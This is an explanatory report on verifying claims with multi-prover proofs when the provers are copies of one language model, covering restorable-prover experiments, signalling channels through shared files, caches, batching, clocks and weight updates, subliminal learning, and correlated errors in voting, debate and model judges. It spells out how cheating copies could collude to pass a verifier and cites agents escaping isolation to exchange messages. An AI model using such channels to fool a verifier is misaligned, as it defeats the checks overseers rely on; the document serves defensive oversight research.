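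The prover must commit to the record before it learns which answers the verifier will sample. The saved state enforces this order, as cryptography does in other proof systems.

The next table compares the resources needed here with those needed by two protocols from *How to Avoid Debate*. The length of the input is n, the length of the output is m, the number of questions to the black box is ℓ, and the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is D. The running times leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

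| Protocol | Verifier's time | Cheating provers covered | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Avoid Debate*, without cryptography | εℓD + 1/ε + n | All | Polynomial |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, with cryptography | 1/ε + n | Only those that run in polynomial time | Polynomial |
| Guan and colleagues | n + m + 1/ε | All that the verifier can restore | Linear in the size of the computation |

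The first row applies when no question to the black box depends on an earlier answer; otherwise the overhead is higher. In the last row, the verifier must also read a description of the computation once beforehand. It can reuse that work for any number of inputs, so this method suits computations that are run many times.

### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol and tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their black box was a small neural network that takes only six of an image's nonzero pixels as input and predicts the digit. It was right for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel samples. Each computation ran the network on many such samples from one image and determined whether more than half of the predictions matched a given digit.

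The experiment used 50 images and raised the number of views from 256 to about 67 million (2⁸ to 2²⁶). A few images had too few different views for the two largest sizes. The soundness error was at most 2⁻⁴⁰ in a single run. The table gives median results, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Views in the computation | Views the verifier checked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
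|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| About 66,000 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

Across all sizes, the verifier checked a median of 74 to 80 views. This number hardly changed because the median robustness of the computations stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier was faster than direct computation only above about seven million views.

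These times make the protocol look worse than it might be in practice, because the program looked up the network's answers in a table computed in advance. A human judgement takes far longer than a lookup. At ten seconds each, 80 judgements would take about 13 minutes and 67 million would take 21 years.

Guan and colleagues concede that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful only if the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, or uses early answers to choose later questions, and these computations did neither. The researchers selected images whose 256-view computations were at least 1/8-robust, so the results don't show how common robustness is. They drew the views at random, whereas debaters in the 2018 experiment that inspired the test chose which pixels to reveal.

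### What restoring saves in computing time

A second experiment measured the benefit of restoring the prover in an ordinary computation without a black box. In *Flock*, Bünz, Rothblum and Wang (2026) describe a system that proves that large batches of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, were calculated correctly. They report that it proves one widely used type of hash more than nine times faster than the previous best system, so it is a demanding standard for comparison.

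Flock also starts from an IOP, but its verifier cannot restore the prover. The prover instead uses cryptography to commit to its strings and produces a short proof that anyone can check later without asking questions. Guan and colleagues took the same IOP, removed the cryptographic commitments, and let the verifier restore the prover before each question. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. The largest batch had about a million hash calculations, which took their prover 10.6 seconds and Flock's 19.8.

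Part of this gain came from dropping the cryptography and encoding only the parts of the strings that the verifier asked about. Part also came from a lower security setting. A cheating prover in Flock can keep trying in private until a false proof passes, so Flock is designed to make this take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. In an RIP, the verifier sees every attempt, so Guan and colleagues consider an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ low enough. Even over a million proofs, the chance that a false one gets through would be about one in a million.

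Another reason they avoid cryptography is that its security rests on unproven assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that if correct would refute a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain problems and speed up attacks on a common form of encryption. An RIP doesn't need such assumptions, but it does require the verifier to control the machine.

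### From test programs to language models

The provers in both experiments were ordinary programs, and nobody has yet published a test with a language model as the prover in an RIP. Guan and colleagues also don't count the computing resources needed to save and restore the prover. Their protocols restore it before every question, which with a real model means copying the model's state each time. That state includes the text so far and usually a large store of intermediate results, so a long record could make the copying use a lot of resources.

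Human judgement also fits the theory imperfectly, because the definitions assume that the black box gives a fixed answer to each question and that the prover can consult it as often as the computation requires. An AI model would probably have to predict most of the human answers. The published protocol rejects after a single mismatch, so if the model predicted correctly 99 per cent of the time and the verifier checked 77 answers, an honest model would pass in only 46 per cent of runs. The verifier could allow for a few mismatches, since in the MNIST test a false claim would have needed about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong.

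An honest prover also has to encode millions of values without a mistake. A language model would almost certainly use a separate program for this, so the verifier would have to save and restore that program's memory along with the model.

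## Copies that share context, memory or an environment

If the verifier restored the model but not that program's memory, the memory might still hold the previous question. Separate copies have a similar problem whenever one can change something that another later reads. Either one creates a signalling channel, and even a very narrow channel can make a proof worthless.

### What one leaked bit can do

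Suppose both copies in the triangle game colour corners 0, 1 and 2 red, blue and red. They lose only when the first copy receives corner 2 and the second receives corner 0, because both then answer red.

Now suppose the first copy sends the second a single bit, which is 1 if the first received corner 2 and 0 otherwise. The second copy follows the same colouring as before, except that it answers blue for corner 0 when the bit is 1. If the second copy receives corner 0 and the bit is 0, the first must have received corner 0 too, so red is the right answer. For the other two corners, the original colours always win. The copies' best chance of winning therefore rises from 5/6 to 1, even though the bit doesn't distinguish corner 0 from corner 1.

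If the bit instead arrives with probability p, and the second copy knows whether it has arrived, the copies win every round in which it arrives and five in six of the others. Their chance of winning a round is therefore p + (1 − p) · 5/6 = 5/6 + p/6. The verifier can make up for the leak by playing more rounds if p is less than 1, but not if p is 1, because the copies then win every round.

| Chance that the bit arrives | Chance of winning one round | Rounds needed to push the chance of winning them all below 1 per cent |
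|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.850 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 275 |
| 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

### A limit for any number of bits

The triangle game has a high soundness error even when nothing leaks. A proof with a much smaller error can tolerate a small leak, because separated provers could have guessed the leaked bits. Suppose c bits pass between two cheating provers during the questioning, in either direction, and the provers get a false claim accepted with probability W. Let s be the soundness error of the same proof without the leak.

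1. Two other provers, fully separated, agree on a random string of c bits before the questioning starts.
2. Each follows the cheating provers' plan. Wherever the plan needs a bit from the other prover, it uses the corresponding bit of the random string.
3. For any given outcome of the verifier's coin tosses, the original provers would have exchanged one particular string. The random string matches it with probability 1/2ᶜ.
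4. When the strings match, the separated provers give exactly the same answers as the original ones. They therefore get the false claim accepted with probability at least W/2ᶜ.
5. Separated provers with shared randomness cannot succeed more often than s allows, so W is at most 2ᶜ · s.

This limit is an inference from the definition of soundness, not a published result about AI models. The same factor applies when a seed reveals some of the verifier's random choices, but here those choices may be perfectly random and secret until the verifier asks its questions.

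In some games the copies can reach the limit. In one such game, the verifier sends the first copy a random ten-bit number and accepts if the second copy names it. Without a leak, the second copy can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 1/1,024. If all ten bits leak to it, it succeeds every time.

Guan and colleagues ran their experiments with a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰. For a two-prover proof with the same error, leaks would have these effects:

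| Bits leaked | Limit on the chance of cheating | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | One in a trillion |
| 10 | 2⁻³⁰ | One in a billion |
| 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | One in a million |
| 30 | 2⁻¹⁰ | One in a thousand |
| 40 | 1 | No limit |

Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary computer text. A leak can also take forms other than text, and its size depends on how many cases the receiving copy can tell apart. A choice between leaving a file alone and changing it carries one bit, and a choice among 16 file names carries four.

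The effect of a leak also depends on whether it grows with the length of the proof. If the leak totals ten bits, the verifier can make up for the lost certainty by asking more questions, which takes 39 extra rounds in the triangle game. If one bit leaks in every round of that game, repetition doesn't help. A proof with an error of 1/3 per run tolerates leaks better. One leaked bit per run raises the limit on the error to 2/3, and the verifier can still get the overall error below 2⁻⁴⁰ with 69 runs instead of 26.

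### What copies can safely share

A simple test for anything the copies share is whether it would have looked different to the second copy if the first had received a different question.

A document that every copy receives before the questioning passes this test, because it is part of the agreed strategy. It may be any length and include a prepared answer to every possible question. In the triangle game, such a document could tell each copy which colour to give for each corner, and the copies would still win with probability at most 5/6.

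A document fails the test if the first copy can change it after receiving its question and the second copy reads it later. Altering one word would be enough for the copies to win the triangle game every time. The channel exists even if the first copy edits the document for a good reason, such as recording its progress.

Shared material can change without revealing one copy's question to the other. For example, if both copies read a web page with the current temperature, they have shared randomness, which is harmless as long as it is independent of the questions. A file that both copies can read but not edit may still be a channel between them, for instance if the verifier's software logs each question there.

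| What the copies share | When it carries no question | When it carries a question |
|---|---|---|
| A transcript | It ends before the first question | It includes another copy's exchange with the verifier |
| Persistent memory, meaning notes that a system keeps from one conversation to the next | The engineer freezes it before the questioning | A copy loads notes from after another copy's question |
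| Files | The copies can only read them, or each copy has its own duplicates | One copy can change a file that another reads later |
| Tools | The same request always gets the same reply, as with a calculator | A reply can depend on another copy's requests |
| Weights | They stay the same throughout the questioning | An update uses another copy's exchange |
| A server | One copy's work has no effect on another's answers or timing | One copy's work can affect another's answers or timing |

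Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve the problem. If the verifier questions the second copy first, anything that copy leaves behind can reach the first copy. In the triangle game, one bit sent in that direction also raises the chance of winning to 1.

A human expert can also be a channel between the copies if both may ask the expert for a judgement. Unlike the black box in the theory, a real expert remembers the first copy's request and may mention it to the second, or answer the second differently because of it. Using two experts who don't talk to each other would avoid this, but the experts may disagree, and honest copies could then contradict each other.

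Deleting text from a copy's context has the same weakness. For example, if debaters keep notes in a shared file, a copy under cross-examination may find the deleted part of the debate there.

The copies may communicate between rounds, as in the protocol by Babai and colleagues. In the triangle game, they could discuss every finished round in a shared file, and their chance of winning the next one would still be at most 5/6. The engineer only has to keep the file closed from before the first question of a round is sent until the last answer arrives.

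Reliably isolating copies from one another can be difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents got around their intended isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Storage that the verifier does not restore

A restored model needs stricter isolation than two separate copies. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind. In the triangle game, a prover needs little storage to cheat.

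In the version for a restored model, the verifier asks about the two ends of one edge, and the soundness error is 2/3. Suppose the model can leave a mark in a file that the verifier does not restore. It can then answer red and make a mark if it finds none, and answer blue if it finds one. The two ends always get different colours, so the model wins every round.

The mark shows only that this is the second question, not which corner the verifier asked about. Two separate copies would gain nothing from it, since their role labels already provide that information. If the first copy always answered red and the second always answered blue, they would lose whenever the verifier asked both about the same corner, which happens half of the time. The verifier skips those checks for a restored model, so the model can pass by using the mark to answer red first and blue second.

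For the same reason, a clock can break the proof. Restoring a model doesn't reset the clock, so a model that can see the current time may work out that it has already answered a question. The verifier can prevent this by hiding the clock or by showing the same time after every restoration.

Leaks also add up faster in a restored model than in a separate prover. A separate prover remembers a bit it has received, so that bit counts only once towards the limit of 2ᶜ, but a restored model forgets the bit and may find a different one the next time it looks. If it checks a one-bit flag before each of a hundred questions, the flag can count as a hundred bits.

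Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state the verifier can save. Restoring a virtual machine also restores the files inside it. But the verifier can't take back an email, undo a change to somebody else's website or make a human expert forget a conversation. The model must therefore have no access to anything the verifier can't restore, or at least no way of learning about the changes it has made there.

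### Servers that handle several copies at once

Even if two copies share no files or tools, they may run on the same server. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch to save time, and the batch can affect how the hardware divides up long sums. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can change a model's next word if two words are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

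*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives example code in which batch size determines how many pieces the hardware splits a calculation into. The same request can therefore produce different outputs. According to *CoRun* (2026), the make-up of a batch depends on when requests arrive, how long they are and how far the server has got with each answer. This is a major reason the same prompt can produce different text even with the same settings and seed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying the effect as a primary reason that most public language model services seem unpredictable.

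If both copies' requests are in the same batch, the second copy's answer can depend on the length of the first copy's question or answer. This breaks the rule that each prover's messages depend only on its own exchange, so the soundness error no longer applies automatically. It is much less dangerous than a shared file, because the effect changes answers unpredictably and a copy could not easily use it to send a chosen bit. Training could also reward some useful dependence on the batch that neither the copies nor the engineers had noticed, especially if the copies trained together on the server that later runs the proof.

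Batching is probably a bigger problem for honest copies. Many multi-prover proofs ask two provers the same question and reject if the answers differ. Two honest copies with identical weights, inputs and seeds may fail this check just because the server processed their inputs in different batches. A verifier that compares long answers word for word would be particularly likely to reject a true claim.

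Running the copies one at a time removes the batching effect, but a shared cache can still link them. Servers often store their calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when another request starts with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this affects a model's output, sending requests one at a time so that batching can't affect the results. Reusing the cache changes how many pieces of text the server processes in one pass, which can also change the rounding. The paper cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. That study named caching as one of the causes.

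A cache also affects timing, because the server responds faster when it can reuse earlier work. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 companies that offer access to language models. Response times revealed caching at eight of them. At seven of these, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could learn something about another's prompts.

For two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, only users within the same organisation shared a cache. This protects customers from one another, but it does not separate two copies run by the same customer. The amount of text the server can reuse for the second copy, and therefore the processing time, may depend on whether both copies received the same question. In the triangle game, knowing whether the questions match is enough for the second copy to win every time. A copy can't normally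 measure how long its own input took to process, so this is mainly a danger if it has access to timing information.

Response times alone can't rule out a shared cache. The audit found no sign of caching in the response times of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, even though DeepSeek offers caching and its replies included the amount of text that had come from the cache. These results date from early 2025, and providers may have changed their systems since.

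Engineers can make a model's output independent of the batch by using programs that always add numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that this slows down every request, including those that don't need it, and suggests this may be why it is mostly used for debugging and verification. *CoRun* instead fills each batch to a fixed size and ties the random numbers to each request rather than to its place in the batch. For a proof, the simplest solution may be to give each copy its own machine. The verifier then has to pay for the extra hardware but no longer needs to estimate how many bits a shared server could leak.

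### Weights that change between questions

Shared weights are harmless if they stay the same throughout the questioning. But if an engineer trains the model on the first copy's exchange and then runs the second copy with the updated weights, the second copy's answers can depend on the first copy's question. In effect, the copies can still plan together after the questioning has begun.

The engineer might try to avoid this by removing every mention of the question from the training text. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that this might not work. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait.

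*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no references to cats. When they ask the student its favourite animal, it sometimes enthusiastically names the cat.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the two models need to have in common. It used small language models from the Pythia family, some of which started training from the same random weights or were trained on text in the same order. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did, where the comparison students' numbers came from a model without the preference.

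| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the training text, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference can therefore pass between different models, but it passes far more strongly between copies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student can learn the preference from the teacher's numbers only if it shares the internal structures that turn the preference into a slight shift in those numbers. The paper concludes that both models must have the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results contradict this, since some preferences passed even between models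 with different designs. But the results fit a weaker version, in which models that don't share the teacher's weights can still pick up the preference from the numbers, but only poorly.

Part of this code is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as in the originals but in no meaningful order. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. An engineer who shuffled the first copy's output before training on it could therefore leave much of the signal in place.

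Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it did not appear in three larger models when training adjusted all their weights. It appeared most readily with LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect by adjusting all the weights, but in a much smaller model, with 160 million weights instead of seven or eight billion. It is uncertain how strongly the effect would appear in today's largest models under ordinary training.

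These experiments are only indirect evidence about provers. The student learns a lasting preference from thousands of examples, whereas a cheating copy would need to tell another copy which question it received. The student also has to train on the teacher's output, so two copies with fixed weights cannot influence each other this way.

A code shared by the copies doesn't change the limit of 2ᶜ, because the argument for that limit already lets the provers agree on any code they like. But an engineer can't safely let text pass between copies just because it looks innocent, since a filter that removes every recognisable message may leave one that only another copy can read. The engineer should instead count how many bits the text could carry. Ten numbers between 0 and 999, for example, can carry almost 100 bits, far more than the 40 needed to cancel a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

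## Copies whose answers are counted as independent votes

The most practical objection to using copies of one model is that they make the same mistakes, so agreement among five copies may show only that they have the same weights. This objection is valid for voting, where a verifier asks several copies the same question and takes the most common answer. It does not affect the soundness of a multi-prover proof, which rests on a different assumption.

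A majority vote works well only if the voters' errors are independent, or at least not too strongly correlated. Keeping the voters apart does not ensure this, since two copies on separate machines can misread a sentence in the same way. A multi-prover proof needs provers that cannot communicate, and its soundness error already covers provers whose answers always match.

Suppose a verifier asks five copies whether two colours are enough for the triangle, and all five wrongly answer yes. If the verifier counts votes, it takes their agreement as a sign that the answer is right, and a hundred more copies would only enlarge the majority. If it instead plays the triangle game with two of these copies, they win at most five rounds in six. Even if they use the same colouring, it gives both ends of at least one edge the same colour.

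Two models with unrelated errors would be much better voters than two copies of one model. But the two models would still win the triangle game every time if they could see each other's questions.

### Five voters who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time

Suppose five voters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is 10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 per cent. If their errors are identical, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single voter.

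Copies of a model will usually fall in between. Suppose a shared fault makes all five wrong on 5 per cent of questions. Each voter must then be wrong on about 5.3 per cent of the other questions to reach an overall error rate of 10 per cent. If those remaining errors are independent, they add about 0.1 percentage points to the majority's error rate, bringing it to about 5.1 per cent.

The table includes two further cases. In all five, each voter is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

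| How the errors are related | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong | All 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | Almost never | 0.001% |
| Half the questions are hard, and each voter is wrong on 20% of those and no others | 2.9% | Almost never | 0.016% |
| All voters are wrong together on 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |
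| A sixth of the questions are misleading, and each voter is wrong on 60% of those and no others | 11.4% | 16.3% | 1.3% |

In the last case, voting makes the result worse. A single voter gets two in five of the misleading questions right, but the majority vote of a large group gets nearly all of them wrong.

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) explains the pattern. Adding voters eventually removes the majority's error if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. If a shared cause makes voters more likely to be wrong than right on some questions, adding voters moves the majority's error rate toward the fraction of questions affected.

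Researchers often summarise the problem as a number of "effective votes". If ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), N voters count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 votes. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters count as only about ten.

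This number measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. In the table's second case, the correlation is about 0.11, so the voters never count as more than nine independent ones, but a large majority is still almost always right.

A verifier can also change its threshold, the number of votes it requires to accept a claim. If it requires all five, the chance of accepting a false claim in the last case falls from 11.4 to 1.3 per cent. The same rule hardly helps against a fault that makes every voter wrong at once. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose thresholds. Its model of the correlations predicted losses on questions not used to fit it, which suggests that past votes can help a verifier choose a threshold.

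### How often one model repeats its mistakes

Running one model several times usually gives similar answers, even with different sampling seeds. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that vote on behalf of individual people, running each model five times per person. Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote all five times for 99.3 to 99.6 per cent of people, and Meta's Llama for 84 to 90 per cent.

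A model's error rate for the group of people it represented worst was statistically the same with one run as with a majority of five. This is stronger evidence that voting does not help than consistency alone, because a model that is always right is also consistent. Llama's answers varied more than Claude's, but this variation did not make its majority more accurate.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) examined voting on legal documents. On 30 test items, taking the majority answer from three calls to the same model changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.1 percentage points across four models. Another 93 items gave no clear evidence of a benefit. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also overruled some right ones that only one call had produced.

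An engineer might try to make the copies' errors differ by giving each copy different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt at this in a mathematics competition, for example by telling one copy to start with small cases and another to work backwards. It concludes that this does not work and that the model's ability matters far more.

### How often different models err together

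Replacing the copies with different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that match | Matches expected by chance |
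|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Some are much more tempting than others, so part of the agreement probably comes from the questions and not from similarities between the models. But pairs of models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

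Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87 per cent of such questions, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A verifier that picks voters from different companies could therefore end up with undetected near-copies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure compares the observed agreement c with the agreement e expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

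κ = (c − e)/(1 − e)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would both be right 81 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3 per cent of the time, so they would agree about 81.3 per cent of the time (e ≈ 0.813). If the two models agree on 90 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.46. Unrelated models score 0, and identical models that are certain of their answers score 1. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option, so it can detect similarity that does not show in their final answers.

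Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The models in both studies are now old, but more recent work has also found strongly correlated errors:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left it almost unchanged, at 0.78.
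- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not show which one.

These measurements were made on models that were trying to answer correctly, so a verifier can't use them to estimate how often copies will cheat successfully in a multi-prover proof.

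### Correlated evidence in prover-estimator debate

Some debate protocols also rely on voting. In prover-estimator debate, described earlier, an honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that the argument still holds despite small errors in the probabilities the opponent assigns to its steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a precise condition. In the version that their main theorem uses, changing each estimate by less than ε must change the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2. Let ε be 10 per cent:

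- If a conclusion needs ten steps to be right, almost 10 per cent of doubt about each step can reduce its probability from 100 to about 35 per cent. The argument is not stable.
- If a conclusion follows from the majority of three pieces of evidence, the same doubt about each piece reduces its probability by less than 3 percentage points. The argument is stable.

Their Theorem 8.3 makes arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with the majority answer to s related questions. The theorem requires enough independent evidence, meaning that each of the s answers must be right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n) whatever the other answers are, where n is the length of the input.

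The 2026 forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes what happens if the evidence is not independent. Suppose all the evidence depends on one hidden assumption, which is false with probability δ, and every answer is right if the assumption is true and wrong otherwise. Each piece of evidence then has an error rate of δ and looks reliable when checked alone. The majority is also wrong with probability δ, no matter how many pieces of evidence there are.

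This example does not contradict the theorem, as the post acknowledges. Once one answer is known to be wrong, the others are certain to be wrong too, so they do not meet the required probability of 1 − ε/(4n). (Read literally, the indices in the published formula leave out other evidence for the same question, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that they mean independent pieces of evidence.)

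The harm from the blind spot depends on δ. With ε at 10 per cent and an input of length 1,000, the definition allows each answer an error rate of 1 in 40,000. A single blind spot at that rate would rarely matter. But a long argument may need a million human judgements, and if each had its own blind spot, about 25 would be wrong on average.

The danger is greater when the evidence is weaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the verifier could rely on answers that are right only two thirds of the time if it used more of them and took the majority. Enough answers would reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1 in 40,000 if the copies' errors were independent, but it would stay at one third if the copies shared a complete blind spot.

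The post is also not quite right that its example is the worst case for a given correlation. For moderate correlations, the worst fault makes each answer wrong only slightly more than half of the time, so it can affect more questions than a complete blind spot without raising the overall error rate. The misleading questions in the voting table have this kind of fault, and on them a majority vote among many voters has a higher error rate than a single voter. A complete blind spot can make the majority at most as bad as a single voter.

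Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already warned that their protocol doesn't check independence and that questions to the human judge cannot verify it. They state that the basic protocol needs stability only so that honest arguments can win, but if voting provides the stability, safety depends on independence. In that case, the debate establishes the result of the majority vote, and if shared errors make that result wrong, an honest debater may defend it.

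The errors in this theorem are human errors, so they can be correlated even if the debaters are not copies. In the discussion of the protocol, Irving accepts that a systematic human bias could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch of the argument. Copies add to the risk if one model or several similar models choose all the evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent.

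The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and rejecting a vote if the worst-case error is too high. It concedes that a patient adversary could first build up a good record. Nobody who works on debate had checked the argument when its author posted it.

### Honest copies with a shared mistake

Shared mistakes can stop honest copies of a model from proving a true claim, though they do not raise the soundness error of a multi-prover proof. Completeness is defined on the assumption that honest provers give the right answers, and the copies may not be able to.

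Suppose two honest copies claim they can colour a ring of 1,000 corners with two colours. The claim is true, because 1,000 is even, but both copies give the same corner the wrong colour, so it matches both its neighbours. If the verifier plays the game described earlier on this ring, the copies lose one round in 1,000.

This is enough to make the honest copies fail. On a ring of 1,001 corners, where the claim is false, cheating provers need to lose only one round in 2,002. To limit their chance of winning every round to 1 per cent, the verifier must play about 9,200 rounds, and the honest copies would win all of those only about once in 10,000 attempts. Allowing a few losses doesn't help, because the best cheating provers lose only half as often as the honest copies.

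Adding more copies would not help, since they would get the same corner wrong. Replacing one copy with a different model could make the provers lose more often. If each prover gave a different corner the wrong colour, and those corners were not neighbours, they would lose one round in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Their answers would also conflict when the verifier asked both about either corner.

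A different model is more useful before the questioning starts. It could check the colouring and correct the mistake, and both copies could then answer from the corrected version. The provers are allowed to plan together before questioning, so this help does not affect soundness.

### A judge with the provers' weights

Shared mistakes are more dangerous if the verifier is also a copy. The verifier in the triangle game only compares two colours, which a simple program can do reliably. But checking some claims requires judgement, such as deciding whether an email is a complaint. If another copy of the model makes that judgement, it may accept the answers that the provers got wrong.

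Kim and colleagues tested this by having one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, and marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was greatest for models from the same company or family. A judge that always gave the same answers as the model it was scoring would award full marks, however many of those answers were wrong.

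Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arose because similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B).

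These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. For exact copies, however, the effect on a proof follows from the protocol. In the spot check described earlier, if just over 100 of the prover's 1,000 email judgements are false, a person who judges 18 of the emails has about a 15 per cent chance of finding none of the errors. If those errors are the model's sincere mistakes and a copy does the checking instead, the copy agrees with the prover on all 18 emails, so the check accepts the false claim every time.

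The soundness theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the verifier gets its answers from the source of judgement named in the claim. When the claim concerns human judgement, a copy can replace the person only if it judges as the person would. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate of each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. A verifier could do this by having people judge a random sample of emails and comparing their decisions with the copy's, paying particular attention to emails on which the copy and the provers agree.
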